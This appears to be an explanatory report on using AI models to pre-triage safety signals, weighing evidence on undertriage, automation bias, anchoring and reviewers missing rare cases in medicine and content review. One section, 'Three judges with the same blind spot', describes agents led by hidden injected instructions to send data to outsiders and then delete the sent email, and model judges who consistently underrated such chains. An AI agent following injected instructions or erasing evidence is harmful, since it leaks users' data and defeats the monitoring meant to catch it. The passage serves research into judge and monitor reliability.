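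Some later tests show similar failures with the most urgent patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's ratings with the levels nurses had recorded for 10,030 real emergency visits. The model undertriaged 13.1% of all patients but 67.1% of those at level 1. Nearly all of the undertriaged level 1 patients were rated just one level too low, so they would still have been close to the front of the queue. The model also lacked the vital signs the nurses had seen, and the sample contained only patients whom the hospital later admitted. Kaiser's nurses made a comparable mistake with patients who needed immediate lifesaving care.

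*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found a smaller gap between overall and high-risk undertriage rates on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of the high-risk ones, compared with 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. Some gap is inevitable because a case at the lowest urgency level can't be undertriaged. But someone who saw only the overall rates would have underestimated the rate for high-risk cases by about 40%.

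Two models from the summer of 2026 did no better on a harder task. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) generated triage conversations from real hospital records and asked models to predict the urgency level the nurse had chosen. GPT-5.6 rated 37% of patients as less urgent than the nurse had, and Claude Fable 5 did so for 41%. Both were less confident when they gave one of the two lowest levels to a patient the nurse had put in the top two, so a company could send low-confidence ratings to a person. That would not work for every model, because most of the others with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident when making them as when they were right. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they missed an emergency.

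That psychiatric test is also the best evidence that models don't always rate towards the middle. The 15 chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies but rated only 19.6% of the cases at the second-lowest level correctly, and 763 of their 786 errors were overtriage. They put the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more.

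A model can rank cases well and still label them badly, because the labels depend on where the cut-offs lie. If the model ranks severe cases only a little too low, a company can fairly easily move a cut-off to catch them, though this causes more false alarms. Moving the cut-off won't help with a case like the asthma attack if the model ranks it below thousands of harmless ones.

### Three judges with the same blind spot

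The research closest to AI pre-triage of safety signals is *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, July 2026), which tested how well models judge the actions of AI agents. It used logs of agents working with email, calendars and files, where an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agents read. Its severity scale runs from 0 (no harm) to 6. Level 3 is an irreversible action that affects only the user, such as deleting a file. Level 4 reaches an outsider, for example by emailing them data, and level 5 gives someone new access. Level 6 is a chain of harmful actions that escalates, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the sent email.

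A rule-based program with access to the attacker's goal set the reference grades. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then graded 188 of the logs, half of them harmless, without access to those grades. The models matched the program exactly in 86% to 97% of cases. Their agreement with one another was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Despite this high agreement, all three models gave every level 6 chain a grade of 4.

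The averages look so good because the sample had only three such chains. A judge who graded the other 185 logs perfectly but underrated all three of these worst cases by two levels would still match the program 98.4% of the time. Weighted kappa, another common measure of agreement, penalizes large errors more than small ones, but this judge would still score about 0.99 on it. Agreement among judges is even less informative here, because judges who all underrate the chains in the same way still agree with one another.

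Three chains are too few to establish a general weakness, and the grades are open to question. The judges were told to score "the single worst outcome", which may have steered them away from considering the chain as a whole. In the paper's own table, emailing an outsider is level 4 and deleting an email is level 3, so it isn't obvious that the deletion made things worse. The judges also tended to rate harmless logs too high, so they weren't lenient in general. But a reviewer would want to know that evidence was deleted after a leak, and a label of 4 wouldn't set those logs apart from the 79 ordinary level 4 cases in the sample.

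Adding more model judges may not help much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the criticisms that people and models made of 82 scientific papers. The criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. If three judges each had an independent 10% chance of missing a severe case, all three would miss only 1 in 1,000 severe cases. But if they share a blind spot, all three together are almost as likely to miss a case of that kind as one judge alone.

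Averages can also hide the opposite error, which is rating minor problems as severe. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) found that most of the AI reviewing systems tested marked between 25% and 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive, although the people who decided on those papers had treated none of the official reviewers' concerns as decisive. Two systems could have the same overall accuracy even if one rejected nearly everything and the other found few problems. A company choosing a model for pre-triage would need to see its error rates at each level of severity, measured on enough severe cases to be reliable.

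### People also miss what they rarely see

Even when the model correctly flags a severe case, a reviewer who has been reading mostly false alarms may miss it. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, the volunteers also gave up quickly, typically taking less time to decide that an image had no tool than to find one.

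Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe also allowed corrections but used more realistic baggage images, and people still missed many rare targets. Other experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that rarity mostly makes people less willing to say "yes", rather than less able to see the target. This resembles the problem of badly placed cut-offs in models.

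The effect also appears among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Reading a transcript is different from scanning an image, but there is some evidence from text. In *Hacking the Human*, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and an attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

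In the example of a million conversations, about 0.9% of the queue is severe, close to the rarest condition in these experiments. If reviewers missed 30% of the severe cases in the queue, they would catch 63 of the 90. Without the model's filtering, severe cases would be about 90 times rarer, so pre-triage probably reduces this problem overall. But the problem complicates the obvious remedy for the model's own misses, which is to flag more conversations. Suppose the company lowers the cut-off until the model catches 98 of the 100 severe cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The queue grows to about 50,000, and only 1 case in 511 is severe. Even if the reviewers had time to read them all, they would catch no more severe cases than before if their miss rate rose from 30% to about 36%.

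## Anchoring, automation bias and reasonable trust in a label

People miss rare severe cases even when the label is right. A wrong label may make matters worse by changing how the reviewer interprets the evidence. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), the largest study of this effect, concerns a few words typed by triage nurses. It covers 108,019 emergency visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lung, which doctors have to look for with separate tests.

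Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The note usually mentioned only breathlessness, but in 4.1% of visits it also named heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF". The results below compare visits to the same doctor and adjust for age, vital signs, several risk factors for clots and the severity of the heart failure.

| | Note named heart failure | Note did not |
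|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note named heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot than when it was neutral, and they started the tests later. Yet about the same proportion of patients in both groups were found to have a clot within a month. Doctors found about a fifth of these clots during the visit when the note was neutral, but only about a fifteenth when it named heart failure.

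The evidence on missed diagnoses is weaker than the study's size suggests. Only about 4,400 notes named heart failure, and the diagnosis rate in that group before adjustment was 0.05%, or about two patients. At the other group's rate, there would have been ten or eleven. The evidence for the drop in testing is much stronger because it involves hundreds of patients. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

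### Whether the note carried real information

Patients whose nurses wrote "heart failure" in the note had lived with it for longer than the other patients and had gone into hospital for it more often. They were also less likely to have had cancer, an earlier clot or a fast heartbeat, all of which make a clot more likely. A sensible doctor might therefore treat the note as a good clue and test these patients for clots less often.

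Ly and colleagues answer this with the 30-day figures. If the note had identified patients who really were at lower risk, fewer of them should have turned out to have clots.

That answer is fairly convincing, but it has gaps. The margin of error allows for a clot rate about a fifth lower in the group whose notes named heart failure. The count also assumes that a clot found three weeks later was already there during the visit. Most clots in both groups were found after the visit, and any that formed after it are weak evidence of the risk on the day. However, doctors who test less find fewer clots, so the recorded rate may understate the true one in the group they tested less, which would strengthen the answer.

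Patients who blame their heart failure for their breathlessness may also say so to both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctor may be responding to the patient without ever reading the note. Something in the note, or in the story behind it, probably influenced doctors more than the information in the note justified, but Ly and colleagues can't isolate the written words as the cause.

### Three reasons to follow a label

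When a reviewer of safety signals closes a case with a low label, the company's records show that the case was closed but not how the reviewer decided. It could be anchoring, if the reviewer read the transcript but stayed too close to the label, or automation bias, if the reviewer only skimmed the transcript. It could also be reasonable trust, if the reviewer read the transcript carefully, treated the label as evidence from a model that is usually right, and concluded that the case was probably harmless.

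Watching how people search helps to separate these explanations. The Veterans Affairs doctors ordered more tests for heart failure, the condition named in the note, so they hadn't stopped looking. Asking people for their reasons also helps a little, though they don't always know why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a mammogram rating after seeing an AI's opinion. Their reasons were fairly evenly split between the AI pointing to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, they mostly said they trusted the AI. Noticing an overlooked lump is a better reason to change a rating than deferring to the AI.

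How often reviewers follow a label doesn't show whether they follow it in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 cases correctly as severe or not severe, and two reviewers each follow it 80 times. One follows only the correct labels and makes no mistakes. The other picks at random which labels to override, and so accepts about 16 wrong ones and rejects about 16 right ones. That is about 32 mistakes, 12 more than if the reviewer had followed every label.

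### Counting a label twice

To judge whether a reviewer gave a label too much weight, we need to know how much it deserved. Suppose a company asks a reviewer to read every case that outsiders report, whatever label the model gave it, and that 1 in 10 of these cases is severe. The odds that a case is severe are then 1 to 9. The reviewer reads a transcript and finds it alarming, and transcripts like it are 20 times as common among severe cases as among harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%.

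The model rated this case low. Like the model in the earlier example, it has a sensitivity of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. It gives a low label to 10% of severe cases and 99% of harmless ones, so a low label multiplies the odds that a case is severe by 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1.

odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22

The label therefore lowers the reviewer's probability estimate from 69% to 18%. No bias is involved, since a reviewer who kept the original estimate would be ignoring good evidence.

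Suppose the reviewer sees the label before reading. Passages that would have looked like preparation for an attack now look more like homework, and such a transcript seems only twice as common among severe cases as among other cases, instead of 20 times. The label has already reduced the weight of the transcript as evidence by a factor of ten. If the reviewer then lowers the odds by another factor of ten because the model is usually right, the result is (1 ÷ 9) × 2 × 0.1, or about 0.02.

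Whether this matters depends on the threshold for escalating. Under the rule from the discussion of overtriage, a company that considers a missed severe case nine times as bad as a false alarm should escalate any case with more than a 10% chance of being severe.

| What the reviewer does with the low label | Estimated chance that the case is severe | Escalates? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 69% | Yes |
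| Counts it once | 18% | Yes |
| Lets it colour the reading, then counts it again | 2% | No |

Of these three readers, only the one who counts the label twice stays silent. The mistake is using the label both to interpret the transcript and as a separate reason to doubt it, which a reviewer may do without noticing. A reviewer who used the label only to interpret the transcript would have odds of (1 ÷ 9) × 2, which is the same 18% probability.

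A fourth reviewer who went by the label alone would put the chance at 1%. The double-counter reads the whole transcript and reaches almost the same estimate. A log showing that reviewers spend ten minutes on each case is therefore poor evidence that their reading adds much to the label.

### When the model and the reviewer read the same text

Multiplying the two factors assumes that they are independent among severe cases and among harmless cases. Within each group, the model must be equally likely to give a low label whether or not the case looks alarming to the reviewer. This is unlikely to be exactly true, since the model and the reviewer read the same transcript.

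If the assumption fails, 0.1 is the wrong factor. The right factor is the rate at which the model gives a low label to severe cases that look like this one, divided by the rate for harmless cases that look like this one. Suppose the transcript shows a kind of attack that the model rates low 30% of the time instead of 10%. The factor is then about 0.3, and the chance that the case is severe is 40%. If the model misses every attack of this kind, as three models did with Owiredu-Ashley's escalating chains of harmful actions, the label is uninformative and the reviewer's estimate should stay at 69%.

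A reviewer can also trust a low label too little. A model may flag nearly everything that looks alarming, so that a low label on an alarming transcript means the model has detected signs of an innocent explanation. If it gives low labels to 2% of alarming transcripts that are severe and 60% of those that are harmless, a low label lowers the chance that the transcript is severe to 7%, and not escalating is correct. A reviewer who knows only the model's overall sensitivity can't tell which situation applies.

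In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

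To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(factor from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

Someone who used both sources correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. In the best fit, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Ignoring this overlap can leave someone worse off than having no AI, whereas underweighting the AI can only waste some of its value. When the AI's predicted chance of a condition was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas using both sources correctly would have lowered them.

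The radiologists counted the X-ray twice, once through their own eyes and once through the AI, whereas the reviewer in the example counted the label twice, which amounts to a *b* of 2. With the radiologists' weights, the reviewer would have ended up at about 53% and escalated without hesitation. The example shows how a careful reader could talk themselves out of escalating a severe case, but this experiment suggests that the average expert leans the opposite way. The experts varied widely around that average, though, and they had no reason to defer to a queue that the AI had sorted.

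### How far people move towards advice

The weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the initial gap, has the same problem. In the reported-cases example, the label alone implies a 1% chance of severity. The reviewer who counts the label once moves from 69% to 18%, a weight of about 0.75. The reviewer who counts it twice has a weight of 0.98. Here 0.75 is the correct weight, even though it looks like heavy dependence on the model.

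For numerical estimates there is a simple benchmark. If both the person and the adviser are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is

(person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

When a judge and an adviser are equally accurate, the judge should give the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the judge's, the best weight is 0.8.

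Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how far an AI's estimates shift those of medical experts. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

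The average weight on the AI was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues interpret these weights as moderate anchoring. They also note that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, though about 50% would generally be rational. By that standard, a weight of 0.51 shows that the AI influenced people but is little evidence of bias.

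Part of it may not even be influence. The 0.51 comes from a variant of the measure that ignores direction:

|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% in the first round and 30% in the second, while the AI's estimate is 50%. The pathologist has moved away from the AI, so the ordinary weight of advice is −1, but the variant ignores direction and gives 0.33. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the reliance the variant measures is just inconsistency. A regression that accounts for direction put the weight on the AI at 0.44. That figure could also be too high, because a second look at the image would tend to bring people closer to the truth, and therefore to any AI that was roughly right.

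The experiment is more informative about accuracy. The AI's help reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a laboratory often needs to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, because a common genetic test is unreliable below that. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, correctly 29 times and wrongly 38 times. The AI thus improved the estimates on average but slightly worsened the decisions that people reversed because of it. The same could easily happen at a company that uses a severity score to decide what to escalate, and the company wouldn't notice if it tracked only the average error.

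The 38 wrong reversals make up about 7% of the assisted estimates. Time pressure didn't make them more common, but it raised their average error from 19 points to 28. Because no group repeated the task unaided, we can't tell how many of the 38 would have happened anyway.

The participants seemed to tell good advice from bad. They put a weight of 0.74 on the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The real difference is probably smaller, because when someone's first estimate was unusually poor, their second would tend to improve even without help, and that improvement would look like trust in good advice. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protected them from its mistakes but may also have reduced how much they benefited from it.

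### Deliberately wrong ratings

Researchers can also supply wrong labels on purpose. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast imaging. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The years of experience in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

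| Group | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong but almost none when they were right. The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow the supposed AI when it overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

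These numbers are striking, but they don't measure harm because, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, the experiment had no comparison with radiologists working without the AI. The very experienced group might have rated only 60% of those 12 mammograms correctly unaided, or 80%. Radiologists who followed a wrong suggestion also didn't necessarily reason badly. They had just seen the AI get ten out of ten right, which is a decent reason to trust it on the eleventh.

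*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include the missing comparison, on a small scale. Nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as a bulging artery. These false alarms did harm by leading inexperienced readers to overtriage. Those readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

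A newer study, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, tested smaller errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. The researchers didn't tell the radiologists that they had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made those ratings wrong but still plausible.

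Radiologists followed the AI's wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it only after an initial assessment, they switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). The least experienced pair made these errors most often, at 42% and 38% respectively, compared with 30% and 28% for the most experienced pair.

The second result is better evidence of harm because the radiologists had already got the answer right. Readers who saw the AI first might sometimes have chosen the neighbouring category without it. Pesapane and colleagues call the switching "anchoring-related", which is confusing because these radiologists abandoned their own first impression for something they saw later.

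Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, but the radiologists always saw them in the final round, after reading the same mammograms twice. Half of the patients had cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be, so Pesapane's team presents the rates as a demonstration of the weakness, not an estimate of how common it is in clinics.

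### When the software marks nothing

The most worrying wrong label in AI pre-triage is a low one on a severe case. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

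On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The same people read the same images both times, and the errors were ones the AI actually made, so this is the clearest evidence here that wrongly marking an image as normal does harm. It also suggests that experience offers limited protection. Although very experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted false alarms, experienced readers in this study were still swayed by false reassurance.

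The AI's false alarms, by contrast, did not harm the readers' performance. On 14 cases where the AI had wrongly marked something, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy patient whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall without the AI. Only two did with the AI, even though it had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers may be more reassured by a low score than alarmed by the mark beside it.

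If the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, their sensitivity would also have fallen and their specificity risen. Everyone read without the AI first, so the design can't fully rule this out. The eye-tracking data count somewhat against it, because the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that the readers put less effort into searching when the AI failed to mark the right spot.

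But the change in gaze was small. On the cancers the AI missed, readers paused on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6%. That alone probably doesn't explain why their sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. They would then be more like the double-counting reviewer than like someone who stopped looking, and a company wouldn't detect the problem by checking only whether its reviewers had opened the whole transcript.

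Reviewers can catch more severe cases overall with a model's help even if they do worse on the cases it misses. Suppose the model misses 10% of severe cases and reviewers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points. They then miss an additional 3.2 of every 100 severe cases. They still catch more overall if the model's flags raise their sensitivity on the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points. If the model misses 30%, they need a gain of about 14 points.

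Large trials suggest that trusting the AI's label is reasonable in breast screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the AI cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez treats the benefit as demonstrated in that setting, and the evidence of harm from wrong suggestions as a signal that needs further testing. The overall gain could still hide lower sensitivity for the kinds of cancer the software tends to miss, since those would be a small share of the total.

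## What reviewers do with AI labels in practice

As in breast screening, people in emergency departments have done better in practice with a model's label than without one. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, studied 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the northeastern United States, before and after nurses' screens began to show a recommended triage level. Before the change, the nurses recognised 78.8% of the patients who needed critical care. Afterwards they recognised 83.1%, so the share they missed fell by about a fifth.

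### A recommended level on the nurse's screen

The tool described in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models fitted to each hospital, not a language model. It estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them. If either of the first two is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and can choose a different level. The estimates are based on vital signs, the main complaint and the patient's existing medical problems, which the Emergency Severity Index leaves out.

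The counts that Levin and colleagues report show how the ratings moved.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

A department can catch more severe patients by rating more people as urgent. These nurses gave a smaller share of patients a top urgency level and still recognised more of those who needed critical care, which suggests they got better at telling severe cases from mild ones. The share of low-urgency ratings rose by almost half. Given how common overtriage was at Kaiser, many such patients had probably been rated too high before.

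The median stay in the departments also fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. A similar gain in a safety queue would raise the chance that someone reads a severe case in time.

Nurses did not, however, become better at recognising patients who needed emergency surgery, even though the tool calculates a separate probability for it.

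Some evidence favours the label even more strongly. In a study by Nover and colleagues (2025), summarised by epocrates, triage nurses predicted whether the hospital would admit each patient, and a model made the same prediction for 46,912 visits. The model identified 70.8% of the admissions and the nurses 64.8%. Combining their predictions did no better than using the model alone. If safety signals worked the same way, a reviewer who overrode the label would on average make the result worse. But the published figures imply that about a fifth of patients were admitted, and the model was trained on 1.8 million earlier visits, far more examples than any company has of a rare kind of attack.

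### The nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the recommendation. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, quotes their finding that nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed "universally performed worse than the AI alone".

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would have done as well as the tool. Nurses who often agreed with the tool did better than it, so most of their overrides must have been correct. Those who seldom agreed would have done better by accepting every recommendation, a clear example of disuse.

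Good nurses would agree with a good tool more often than weaker nurses would, even if none of them saw its recommendations. A link between agreement and accuracy therefore doesn't show that agreeing with the tool made nurses better. Suppose nurses only judge whether a patient is severe, and the tool is right 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and neither can see the recommendation. If everyone's errors are independent, the better nurse matches the tool on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74% of patients, and the weaker nurse on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%.

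Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who often agreed with the AI's recommendations may have had "greater clinical acumen" to begin with. A before-and-after comparison can't rule this out, because it measures change across whole departments and nobody assigned nurses to agree or disagree. Researchers could measure what the recommendation added to each nurse's own judgement by randomly showing it for some patients and hiding it for others.

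The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the overall improvement. The researchers compared the 180 days before each department got the tool with 180 days afterwards, so the two periods covered different seasons. The three departments started using it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which should even out some of the seasonal differences, but the pandemic was also changing who came to hospital in those years. A level 2 rating may also make a patient more likely to go to intensive care, and the nurse would then be counted as having correctly recognised that patient.

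Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, funded the study and bought the tool's maker, StoCastic, in October 2022, while the departments were still introducing the tool. Jeremiah Hinson, the triage researcher who warned that too high a level can bias later clinicians, co-wrote the study. He and Scott Levin are entitled to royalties from the technology and now work for another subsidiary of Beckman Coulter's parent company. These interests don't make the result wrong, but they are a good reason to want a randomised trial from a group with no stake in the product.

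### Faults that reviewers mark only when the model does

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (November 2026), Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues hid a model's findings from reviewers to see which problems they stopped marking. The study concerns 15-second video advertisements that AI generates from online product pages. The videos often show the product incorrectly, for example with a suitcase's wheels in the wrong place. Several models list suspected problems scene by scene. Reviewers accept or reject each finding with a click and add anything the models missed.

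Five of the company's own reviewers checked 120 advertisements this way. Two reviewers then checked 60 of the advertisements with every finding hidden. One of them had reviewed the same 60 two weeks earlier with the findings visible, and had marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes. Without the findings, that reviewer marked it as wrong in 19%. The other reviewer, who was new to the advertisements, marked it as wrong in 33%.

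Fatigue seems to explain part of the drop. Without findings, the reviewer who saw the advertisements both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while the typical time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings, the same reviewer marked 61% and 59%. The model may have helped sustain this reviewer's attention, which would be valuable in a queue where most cases are harmless. But the gap between reviewing with and without findings was already wide in the first 20 advertisements, so fatigue can't explain most of it.

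It is harder to tell whether the extra marks were real faults. Reviewers accepted 75% of the model's findings about the product. But on a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled before the model existed, only 26 of its 56 flags were correct, giving it a *precision* (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.46. At first sight, this suggests that reviewers were accepting many false alarms.

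The study's explanation is that precision depends on the base rate. The model flagged 70% of scenes in the main review but only 47% in the blind set, so the main review probably contained a higher proportion of faulty scenes, which would make more of the flags correct. This explanation fits the numbers if the model's error rates were the same in both sets. In the blind set, the model flagged 26 of 29 faulty scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones. At those rates, flagging 70% of scenes in the main review would mean that about 65% were faulty and about 84% of the flags were correct. Reviewers, who accepted 75% of the flags, would then have been slightly too sceptical.

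However, people who couldn't see the findings marked about a quarter of scenes as faulty in both sets. They should have marked more in the main review if it really had nearly three times as many faults. This comparison is rough, because different people did the labelling and people working without findings tend to miss subtle faults. Those misses also mean that 0.46 may understate how good the model was. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the added marks were right, since nobody labelled the main set blind.

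Other results are mixed. Reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about mispronounced words, so they were not accepting findings automatically. They also accepted findings about garbled text on the product, which is easier to verify, more often than findings about its shape or colour. But a model flagged seven lines of narration in the 60 advertisements, and the reviewer who saw the advertisements with and without the findings marked all seven lines when the findings were visible and only one when they were hidden. The reviewer new to the advertisements marked none.

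Reviewers tended to miss faults that the model had not flagged. Among scenes that several people had reviewed with the model's findings visible, 26 of the 29 product faults it had not flagged were each marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. The software probably contributed, because reviewers can accept a finding with one click, but to add one they have to spot the fault and then select the scene.

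Reviews also took longer with the findings, typically 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9 without them, partly because reviewers had to vote on every finding. The study is much better evidence that findings can change what a person marks than of how large the change usually is, because only two people worked without findings and only one worked both ways.

### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

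A reviewer can also respond to a hard case by admitting doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants to see whether AI advice discourages this. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see answers from a language model that the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

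| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Declined, no AI, money at stake | Declined, with AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, participants with AI answered about 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

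Putting money at stake helped a little. It made participants who could choose whether to ask the AI ask less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Payment raised accuracy in all three experiments when AI was available, to between 14% and 17%, but in only one when it wasn't. In the last two experiments, payment also made people with AI somewhat more willing to decline to answer, but they still declined far less often than people without AI who had no money at stake.

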